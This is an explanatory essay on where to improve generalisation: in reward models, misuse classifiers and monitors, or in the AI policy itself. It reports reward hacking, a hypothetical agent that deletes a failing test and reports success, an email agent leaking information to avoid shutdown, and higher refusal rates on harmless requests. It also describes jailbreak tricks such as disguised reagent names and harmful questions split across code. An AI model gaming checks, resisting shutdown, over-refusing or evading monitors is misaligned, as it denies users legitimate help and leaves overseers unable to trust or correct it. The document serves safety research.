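# Improving the generalisation of reward models, safety classifiers and monitors rather than of the AI policy itself

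## Policies, the models that oversee them, and the question of where to improve generalisation

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from its training data. AI safety researchers want this ability both in the policy, which is the model that acts or answers, such as a chatbot or an agent that writes and runs code, and in the overseeing models, which are learned models that developers place around the policy. A reward model scores the policy's outputs during training, a misuse classifier blocks harmful requests and answers, and a behavioural monitor looks for bad behaviour by the policy itself.

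Work on the policy competes with work on its overseers for researchers and computing time. Researchers disagree about whether a year spent on the overseers improves safety more than a year spent on the policy, and much of the disagreement is about how the policy and its overseers interact.

### One chatbot and its overseers

A company that wants to offer a general chat assistant can start with a language model that has learned to predict text and turn it into a policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the usual three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good example answers. Second, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, people (or another AI model) mark the better answer in each pair, and the company trains a reward model on those choices. Third, the policy writes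 new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. The raters never supply such a number. They only say which of two answers they prefer, so the training needs some way to get from choices to scores, and the standard way is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden true reward $r^*$, and that the chance of a rater choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

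$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, and a wide gap makes the choice nearly certain. The reward model's parameters are then whatever makes the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\, \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

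with $y_w$ the answer that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. With the two answers level it is 0.69, and with the chosen answer 2 points below it is 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that the loss leaves much undetermined. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities. The score therefore has no absolute meaning, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Raters' choices also don't fully reveal the reasons for them. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a medical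 question over a shorter one that omits a vital caveat. That label does not settle how much the rater valued caution and how much concision, or how the same rater would judge two long answers. Many such comparisons narrow the possibilities, but only for the sort of answers that appear in them. If every rejected answer in the data is obviously bad, the reward model has no examples from which to learn the difference between a good answer and a subtly false one.

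The last stage of training includes a KL penalty because a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The penalty subtracts from the score an amount proportional to the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) from a reference policy, often the fine-tuned model. If training still goes too far, true quality stops rising and starts to fall, which is called over-optimisation.

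Once the company deploys the policy, some users will want help making a weapon. A misuse classifier decides whether a request or an answer is harmful, so that the system can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier on the user's input and another on the policy's output, both trained on synthetic examples that follow a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request while the policy is still generating the answer. The change matters when, for instance, a user has told the policy to call chemical reagents "food flavourings", because the answer looks innocent without the request.

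Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen the traffic with a classifier that takes less. Anything it flags goes to the more accurate classifier instead of being refused immediately, so the first stage can tolerate more false positives. In their final system, the first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, which are the numbers the policy's layers compute as it processes text. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, sums the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. It adds almost no compute because the policy has to compute the activations anyway.

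A misuse classifier detects harmful use by users, while a behavioural monitor detects bad behaviour by the policy itself. For example, an assistant working on software might fail to fix a bug, delete the test that revealed it and report success. A misuse classifier would not flag this, because no user asked for anything harmful. The monitor works from the policy's actions, written reasoning or activations. It may be a second language model that reads the transcript, or an activation probe trained on labels for cheating or deceit. The key safety measure for both classifiers and monitors is recall, the share of harmful cases they catch. A classifier that blocks everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without the rate of false alarms.

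A classifier or monitor that misses something lets one bad answer or action through, whereas a reward model that gives a high score to a bad kind of answer causes training to make that kind of answer more frequent. The fault is then in the policy's weights, where it stays after the company stops using the reward model.

### What OOD generalisation asks of a model

Call the distribution of the training data $P$ and the distribution that the model meets in use $Q$. Write $\mathcal{R}_P(f)$ for the risk of a model $f$ under $P$, that is, its average loss on examples from $P$. Zhao splits the risk in use into two terms:

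$$\mathcal{R}_Q(f) = \mathcal{R}_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f).$$

Ordinary learning theory deals with the first term, which concerns whether good results on a finite training sample will hold for new examples from the same distribution. OOD generalisation concerns the second term, which is how much worse the model does when the distribution changes. It can do much worse because the new inputs lie in a region the training data never covered, because the right answers there follow a different rule, or because the model relied on a shortcut. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers because short ones leave things out, length becomes a good predictor of their choices. A reward model can then do well on $P$ by scoring length, but fail as soon as the policy starts to pad its answers.

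No method makes $\Delta$ small for every $Q$. If the training data don't cover some region of inputs, two possible sets of correct labels can match on every training example and differ everywhere in that region, and no learner can be right in both cases. A claim that a classifier generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the shift.

Even when the shift has been named, a model may do poorly on new inputs either because it failed to generalise from its training or because it lacks the ability. For example, a reward model built on a language model with little Spanish will judge Spanish answers badly. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) separates the two causes with a ratio called elicitation, $S/T$. $S$ is the accuracy of a reward model trained on a source dataset and tested on a different target dataset. $T$ is the accuracy that the same underlying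 model reaches when it is trained on examples from the target, and it serves as an estimate of what the model is capable of. If $S$ is 60% and $T$ is 80%, elicitation is 0.75, which means that training on the source achieved three quarters of the accuracy the model is estimated to be capable of on the target.

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar is another separate skill, and a model may be able to do it even when it can't give the right answer. The model can then pass the input to a human or a safer fallback, which often works for a misuse classifier or a monitor. A reward model has to score every answer during a training run, but a developer can build it to give lower scores to answers where its estimate is uncertain.

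### Three sources of shift

New users and topics are the most familiar source of distribution shift. A company might train its classifier on English requests about chemistry, then gain customers in Indonesia or start receiving questions about a disease that did not exist when raters labelled the training data. Nobody chooses these inputs to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so average accuracy on a representative sample of them is a fair measure of how much the shift hurts performance.

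An outside attacker, by contrast, deliberately searches for inputs on which the model fails and then uses them. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and told the policy to reassemble it. Such an attack may be vanishingly rare in ordinary traffic, so how hard the worst case is to find matters more than average accuracy. These attacks threaten the policy as well as the overseers, since a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) usually has to succeed against both.

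The remaining source is a change in the policy itself. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write it down for the reward model. The reward model's training examples come from

$$D_{\text{old}}(x,y) = \rho_{\text{old}}(x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),$$

with $\rho_{\text{old}}$ for the distribution of prompts that the raters worked on and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the older policy (or mixture of policies) that wrote the answers. The answers it must judge later come from

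$$D_{\text{new}}(x,y) = \rho_{\text{new}}(x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x),$$

with current prompts and the current policy. The first factor moves when the users change, and the second moves when the policy does. Tang and colleagues keep the two apart because they have different causes and call for different remedies. A company can freeze its prompts completely and still find that its reward model is working out of distribution, after nothing more than a week of training the policy.

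This policy-induced distribution shift is peculiar to overseeing models, and the reason lies in what they take as input. A policy receives prompts from users and material from its surroundings. An overseeing model receives, in whole or in part, what the policy produces, so every update to the policy changes the overseer's inputs even if the world outside stands still. (Policies are not entirely free of feedback. An agent's actions affect what it meets next, and users adapt their prompts to the answers they get. But a policy in service does not have a second model upstream of it that developers keep retraining.)

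For reward models, the shift also has a direction, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score high. It cannot distinguish answers that score high because they are good from those that score high because the reward model is wrong about them, so the policy drifts towards the reward model's mistakes as well as towards quality. The shift therefore resembles an attack, although it requires no attacker, only an optimisation algorithm that increases a score.

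For classifiers and monitors, the change more often comes all at once, when the company replaces the policy with a successor that writes differently or has tools the old one lacked. Activation probes are especially vulnerable because their weights are fitted to one model's activations, and a successor may represent the same idea with quite different numbers. Developers also select for policies that a monitor passes if they consider its verdicts when deciding which training run to keep, even if they never use those verdicts as a training signal. Those policies may pass because they behave well or because the monitor misses their bad behaviour.

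### Deciding where the effort should go

Suppose a safety team has one year. It could collect cases that its monitor gets wrong and train on them, a practice that goes by the name of hardening. Or it could train the policy on honesty across many kinds of task, in the hope that the policy stays honest in kinds it has never met. To compare the two, the team needs the differential safety benefit: how much a line of work reduces risk compared with another use of the same effort, net of any capability it adds. For two projects $A$ and $B$ of equal cost,

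$$\text{benefit of } A \text{ over } B = (\Delta R_A - c\,\Delta K_A) - (\Delta R_B - c\,\Delta K_B),$$

where $\Delta R$ is the risk that a project removes, $\Delta K$ is the capability it adds to AI systems, and $c$ is the extra risk that comes with each unit of capability. There is no agreed unit for any of these, so the formula is bookkeeping and not measurement. It does keep two disagreements from running together. People can differ over how much risk a better monitor removes, and they can agree on that and still differ over $c$, which someone who sees no danger in faster progress will set at zero.

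Any estimate of how much risk this work removes has to include indirect effects, because a better reward model reduces risk only through the policies that developers train on it. A better misuse classifier reduces risk directly, without changing the policy. Work labelled as safety can also add capability, which is easy to overlook. A more accurate reward model may make an assistant more competent as well as safer, and even a classifier with fewer false alarms may let a company release a stronger model sooner.

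There are three positions on where to improve generalisation. The first gives priority to the overseeing models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, supplies the reason, which is that most plans for aligning a main system rely on helper systems to train or check it, and these plans fail if the main system can exploit the helpers. The second gives priority to the policy, because good behaviour that carries over to new situations leaves less for any overseer to catch. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in a project at OpenAI, describes a training programme that aims for such behaviour. The third gives neither general priority, because each depends on the other and which one is better to improve depends on the threat.

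The positions differ on four questions. The most basic is whether judging generalises better than acting. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap, but this advantage may not hold on unfamiliar inputs, where a judge may struggle as much as the model that wrote the answer. The second question is how badly overseeing models fail under the policy-induced shift before their developers can retrain them. The third is whether hardening a reward model improves the policy that trains on it, or only the reward model's test results. The fourth is whether better reward models would also make policies more capable, since a reward model good enough to make a policy reliably honest might, with different labels, make it better at nearly anything else.

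## The case for improving the overseeing models first

The case for improving the overseeing models first is that their errors can spread further. A flaw in a reward model can pass into every policy that a company trains with it, whereas a flaw in one policy affects the people who use that policy.

### Training pressure on the helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the policy the "main system" and any model that helps to train or check it a "helper". In RLHF the helper is the reward model. Training reinforces outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake as well as those that deserve their high scores, and a more capable policy may find these mistakes sooner.

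FAR.AI's researchers also think that failures in the overseeing model can be worse than failures in the policy. A policy with good aims is not necessarily dangerous just because someone can trick it, especially if it can later repair itself, but a policy that exploits the model overseeing it during training may end up with bad aims.

The pressure on the helper depends on the training method. FAR.AI rated five families of alignment proposals on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

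| Proposal | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight | medium | high | high |
| Imitation learning | medium | low | low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | high | low | medium |
| Tools used only to evaluate | low | medium | low to medium |

Reinforcement learning on a reward model trains the policy to earn a high score, even if it does so by fooling the reward model. Scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided, has the same weakness, since an answer that fools both the person and the assistant still earns a high score. Imitation learning has no score to inflate because it trains the policy to match a fixed set of human demonstrations, but the policy stops improving at about human level.

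Iterated distillation and amplification starts from an imitator of this kind, has it split hard questions into parts for copies of itself to answer, and trains the next model to imitate the combined answers. The incentive is low because the method favours questions that the copies can answer reliably. The ability is high because a model is well placed to find the weaknesses of its own copies, and one bad answer can spread through the whole tree of questions. Tools that only evaluate a policy, such as those that examine its internal workings, put no direct pressure on it, but developers still apply some indirect pressure when they act on the results.

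The argument depends on overseeing models being exploitable, and FAR.AI's most striking evidence for this came from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which the adversary could query but whose weights it could not read. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move. Most amateurs could beat the adversary, but it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect.

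KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the hardened program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training that used 8% of the compute spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of the old trick. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a newly trained adversary beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, did not remove the weakness either.

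KataGo is a policy, so these results are no evidence that judges are weaker than agents. They are relevant to reward models because in both cases one network trains against another that stays fixed. However, the Go set-up had no equivalent of the KL penalty, and the adversary was trained only to beat one opponent. The failed defences also suggest that hardening is not easy. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, and it preferred "fault tolerant" alignment methods, which still work when a helper has weaknesses. Its argument gives more support to the claim that the helper's weaknesses matter than to the claim that a year of hardening would remove them.

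Many of those weaknesses may never matter in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, considered a reward model that is wrong only on some set of outputs $\mathcal{Z}$. They proved that if the starting policy $\pi_0$ produces those outputs rarely enough,

$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

then up to training time $T$ the policy stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one that training on the true reward would have produced. Here $\Delta$ is the largest error on $\mathcal{Z}$, $B$ is the length of the longest vector that describes an output, and the distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of outputs. An attacker could find a huge error in $\mathcal{Z}$ that the training run would hardly touch.

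Much of the reply rests on the exponential in the formula. With $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and the largest error possible on a scale from −1 to 1, so that $\Delta=2$, the faulty outputs can have a combined starting probability of at most about 5 in 10 million if $T=1$, but only 2 in 100 billion if $T=2$. The guarantee therefore weakens as training goes on, which is also when over-optimisation becomes a concern. Breaking the condition does not prove harm, however, and the theorem covers only a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients. This leaves a narrower version of FAR.AI's argument, that the errors worth fixing are those the policy can reach during its training. Fresh human labels may correct some of these errors as the policy reaches them, so the dispute is partly about how many labels are needed.

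### One overseer for many policies

An overseeing model can serve several policies, so one improvement to it may benefit all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which checks the outputs of image generation and the video generator Sora 2 and is part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

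Such breadth can reduce accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than the company's general safety models, which reason from written rules. The problem is more fundamental for reward models, because a reward model that is good for training one policy can be poor for training another.

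In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models mainly by asking them to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used 17 of these models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Nine reward models from the Tulu line raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, about 73, came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and raised the average only to 54.5. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so even a modest change of policy could make a reward model with a high benchmark score much less useful for training.

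The same top-scoring reward model was the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers that the policy had already written. Its choices averaged 56.4, while no reward model from the Tulu line exceeded 53.8. The case for reuse is therefore stronger for overseers that select or filter outputs than for those that train a policy.

For training, Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe of a good reward model rather than the finished model. A company would keep the data and method, and build a new reward model for each policy from that policy's own model lineage. This keeps much of the saving from reuse, since collecting good comparisons takes a lot of human work.

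A broader reward model might also be useful for training more than one policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) presents reward models called POLAR, which have an extra pre-training phase and judge an answer using a reference answer. The researchers used them to train policies from two families, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and InternLM3-8B-Instruct. Training with the larger POLAR model raised Qwen's score on AlignBench, a test of chat assistants, from 6.76 to 7.12, while five other reward models raised it to between 6.81 and 7.05. The larger POLAR model also raised Qwen's score on MT-Bench, a similar test, from 8.47 to 8.57. The gains are small and the method needs reference answers, but the results show that a reward model can help policies from more than one family.

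### What a judge can do when in doubt

If an AI agent is uncertain what to do halfway through moving a customer's database, even stopping may leave the data fragmented. An overseeing model that is uncertain about a case can give it a low score or pass it on. If caution does less harm in overseeing models than in agents, then overseeing models don't need to generalise as well, because they have to recognise unfamiliar cases but don't have to judge them correctly.

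Shang and colleagues give this a mathematical basis for reward models. In the simplest version of their theory, each output $y$ has a logit $\ell_t(y)$, a number that sets its probability relative to the others, and training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ell_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - V_t\big),$$

where $\pi_t(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $V_t$ the policy's average score. An output that scores below the average loses ground. Since the average never falls during training in this theory, an output that starts below it stays below it. Scoring an output too low is therefore usually harmless unless it was the best one available. Scoring a bad output too high can draw the policy towards it, or at least slow the policy's progress towards better ones.

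A score that is too low can even help. Suppose the average reward is 0.2, a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.4 and a probability of 50%, and the best answer has a true reward of 1 but a probability of only 1%. Each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for the best one. Training on the true reward therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and may stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would speed up the search for the best one.

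A reward model that marks down everything unfamiliar does more harm than one low score would, because the best answer to a hard question may be unusual, and the model will teach the policy to avoid it. Developers can estimate this harm by scoring good answers that they kept out of training, and they can send some of the doubtful cases to people. An agent can also ask for help, but this is more disruptive because it interrupts the task, while getting a second opinion on an overseeing model's judgement mostly takes extra compute and time.

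A more serious limit is that the overseer has to detect when it is uncertain. If it gives a confident high score to a kind of answer unlike any in its training data, no rule about doubtful cases will apply. The argument from caution therefore requires reliable uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs instead of correct judgements. This may be easier to achieve, but the estimates still have to generalise.

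### From work that people can check to work that they cannot

People can thoroughly check a program of 50 lines, but not one of a million lines. Developers could train a reward model on short programs that experts have examined closely, then use it to score long ones, in the hope that it has learned what makes code correct. A policy trained only on short programs might also generalise to long ones. But if developers want to keep training the policy on long programs by reinforcement, they need a way to score its work, and people can't do that unaided.

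A reward model is also easier to test than a policy. It scores each program, so developers can set aside hard programs whose faults they already know and count how often the model ranks a faulty version below a sound one. Testing a policy requires someone to judge every new program it writes.

The plan's weakness is that the reward model could learn to favour code that looks correct to an expert rather than code that is correct. These two standards give the same labels on every short program that the experts judged correctly. They may give different labels on long programs, and the training data don't determine which standard the model has learned. Testing the model on known faults helps only if those faults resemble the ones that a future policy will produce.

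Developers can still study how well overseers generalise to unfamiliar work in fields where the developers know the answers, as Clymer and colleagues did with their GENIES benchmark, and prefer training methods that do well across many such tests. The policy faces the same ambiguity, since it too may learn to write code that merely looks correct, but a shared problem doesn't favour either one. Generalisation is a reason to improve the overseer first only if judging carries over to unfamiliar work better than acting does.

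### Filtering outputs at run time

A reward model could prevent disasters without ranking good outputs well. Suppose it scores every catastrophic output $y$ below some threshold $\tau$, so that $r(x,y) < \tau$. A company can then release only the outputs that score above $\tau$ and have the policy try again whenever one fails. This filter may reject many good outputs, but it would protect users from harms that show in a single output, however badly the policy generalised.

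Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) described an early, small-scale attempt at this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They had a language model continue short stories and used a classifier to block any continuation in which a character was injured. To make the classifier cautious, they counted every training example that a human labeller had marked "Unsure" as an injury, and they set a threshold so strict that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. On ordinary test data, the final version missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations. Raters preferred the filtered text to unfiltered text about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

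Stories suit this method because one harmless sentence can usually replace another, whereas rejecting a quarter of harmless medical questions would do much more harm. The classifier also still missed some injuries. Human attackers with a tool that suggested word changes took 13 minutes on average to get an injury past the original classifier and 26 minutes after three rounds of hardening. The miss rate on ordinary text was 2 in 2,447 both before and after, so that test alone would not have revealed the improvement.

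Retries create a further problem if the policy keeps producing harmful text, because each attempt gives the filter another chance to miss it. If the filter misses 2 in 2,447 harmful outputs and the misses are independent, at least one harmful output would get through about 8% of the time in 100 attempts, and about 0.25% of the time in three. A company can therefore limit retries and call in a person after a few rejections.

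Current systems aim to make failures rare and hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues combine a probe with a separate exchange classifier in the second stage of their production system, and they measure robustness mainly by how many high-risk vulnerabilities human attackers find per thousand queries. A lower rate is valuable, but it does not establish the one-sided guarantee that the filter argument needs.

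The guarantee is also harder to keep if the filter supplies the policy's training signal, because training would then move the policy towards outputs that the filter wrongly accepts. The miss rate the company measured beforehand would no longer apply. On FAR.AI's ranking, a filter is under less optimisation pressure if the company doesn't use its scores to train the policy or to decide which policy to keep. Even a separate filter can miss harm that an agent spreads over many innocent-looking steps, so the overseer has to read the whole sequence of actions to catch it.

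## The case for improving the policy's own generalisation

How often harm gets past a monitor depends on how often the policy attempts it, as well as on how often the monitor misses it. Suppose an agent tries something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and its monitor has a recall of 90%. Harm then gets through in one task out of 10,000. Raising the monitor's recall to 95% would halve that figure. Halving the rate of attempts would also halve it, provided that the monitor still catches 90% of those that remain.

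The case for working on the policy is that fewer attempts at harmful actions bring benefits that the calculation leaves out. An alarm interrupts the agent's work, and it may come only after the agent has deleted the files. Monitors also protect people only where somebody runs them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's classifiers, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the policy.

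Dispositions also seem to spread widely once a model has learned them. Researchers have found that a model trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, may also give harmful advice and deceive people in unrelated settings, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training strengthens a whole persona that the model had already learned from text. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, a developer could train on a few kinds of situation and improve the policy's behaviour in others that nobody anticipated.

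### Training for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues first looked for signs of such a shared tendency in existing models. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests to see whether models that did well on one test also did well on others. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, since shuffled scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials, but it is weak, so on average a model's result on one test only slightly predicts its result on another.

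They then had a language model write realistic conversations, each based on a description of one of 15 traits and one of 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, which is openness to correction by people. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer. For this one, the policy should prefer the least risky workable plan, define when to abort it and admit the risk that remains.

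These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A baseline model was trained with the same compute on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The more important comparison used 53 evaluations built independently of this dataset, including tests of deception, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) and medical advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

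The strongest evidence of transfer came from a model whose special 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations. Overlap in subject matter therefore can't explain all the gains.

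The conversations alone can't explain these improvements either. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. So the policy's better generalisation depended on a reward signal that could recognise the traits, at least in familiar conversations.

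They also tested whether the good behaviour would persist under pressure. In one test, they put a character description before each conversation and measured the average score on five health evaluations.

| Character in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Adviser who gives forbidden mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
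| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful characters did less damage to the trait-trained model, but the helpful one improved both models by about the same amount. So the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions about its character.

In a second test, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model learned to do so almost as thoroughly as the comparison model: its score on the HealthBench evaluation fell by 0.31, against 0.35 for the comparison model. But the damage spread less. On a set of general alignment questions, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.07 and the comparison model's by 0.46. However, the comparison model had not gone through the reinforcement-learning run, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have been similarly protective.

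Some of the gains come from greater caution. In the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests and the baseline refused 13.2%. For everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases that neither model had refused, so refusals don't explain all of the gains.

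The gains were also smaller on realistic inputs. They averaged 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used data from real traffic, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason not to expect users to see the full 9.1-point improvement.

The training made the model more capable as well as safer. The trait-trained model solved 30.5% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 23.4% for the baseline, and it improved on a test of graduate-level science. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that alignment training need not make a model less capable. For anyone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous, the added capability reduces the training's differential safety benefit.

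### One adapter for misuse and misalignment

To stop misuse, a company can use a classifier that ends the exchange when it detects harm. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) looked instead for a small add-on that would change the policy's answers, to reduce both misuse and the policy's own bad behaviour.

The researchers started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They had a Claude model write about 18,000 documents in which an AI acts on those values, some of them stories and others conversations about difficult decisions. They also made a control set of similar size and style from a handbook on careful work that contains nothing about values. Neither set contained a jailbreak or a harmful request.

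Next they trained a low-rank adapter on each set. A language model's layers contain large weight matrices, and this kind of adapter leaves a matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product $BA$ of two much smaller ones. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. Lowet and Kurzeja then subtracted the control adapter (subscript $K$) from the constitution adapter (subscript $C$):

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K).$$

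The subtraction is meant to remove what the two sets have in common, such as their format and tone, and keep what comes from the constitution. A company can change the strength, $\alpha$, at any time without retraining. For the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, the combined adapter has about 426,000 parameters, roughly one for every 10,000 in the model. Lowet and Kurzeja also built a version that changes the model's activations instead of its weights.

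They compared these adapters with two other defences. One was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The other was refusal steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations. This pattern is computed from the difference between the model's activations on harmful requests it refused and on harmless ones it answered.

All three defences worked about equally well against single-message jailbreaks, but the system prompt became less effective as the conversation grew longer. When Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses before the attack, the model with the system prompt did worse than an undefended model with the same padding, while the adapters still worked. In attacks that build up over many messages, the combined adapters raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points over the undefended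 model. The constitution adapters without the subtraction raised it by about 15 points, and refusal steering raised it by less than a third as much as the combined adapters.

The same adapters reduced misbehaviour that no user had asked for. In one simulation, the model worked as an email agent and could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down. The adapters almost eliminated the leaks, more reliably than either of the other defences.

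At the standard strength, the adapters also raised the model's refusals by 10 to 18 points on harmless requests chosen because they look alarming, and made it worse at programming and using tools. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the effects were generally smaller and less consistent in the other three model families. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who can optimise against the adapter's weights, and they suspect that adapters would add less to a policy whose main training already draws on a constitution. Their results are still good evidence that training on ordinary moral dilemmas can help a small model resist attacks that look nothing like those dilemmas. They also suggest that a monitor could raise $\alpha$ when a user keeps attempting jailbreaks, in which case the defence would depend partly on the monitor's generalisation.

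### Agents that ask for help

Better training can't resolve every unfamiliar situation. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase in its way. Breaking the vase might be bad, harmless or even desirable, and the robot's training is consistent with all three. Constant supervision would help, but people are too slow and too few to check every action, and an AI supervisor can misgeneralise too.

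Plaut therefore wants the agent itself to detect unfamiliar situations, and then to ask for help or do something safe until help arrives. The policy then does part of the job that a monitor would otherwise do. People step in only when the agent asks, so one person could supervise many agents.

Plaut and his collaborators tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask an expert to take over for the rest of the level. Two rules for when to ask worked best. One was to ask whenever the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and the other was to ask at random at each step.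 Asking at random worked because an agent that missed the coin kept playing for longer and so had more chances to ask. Two sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing at random, in advance, which levels to hand over.

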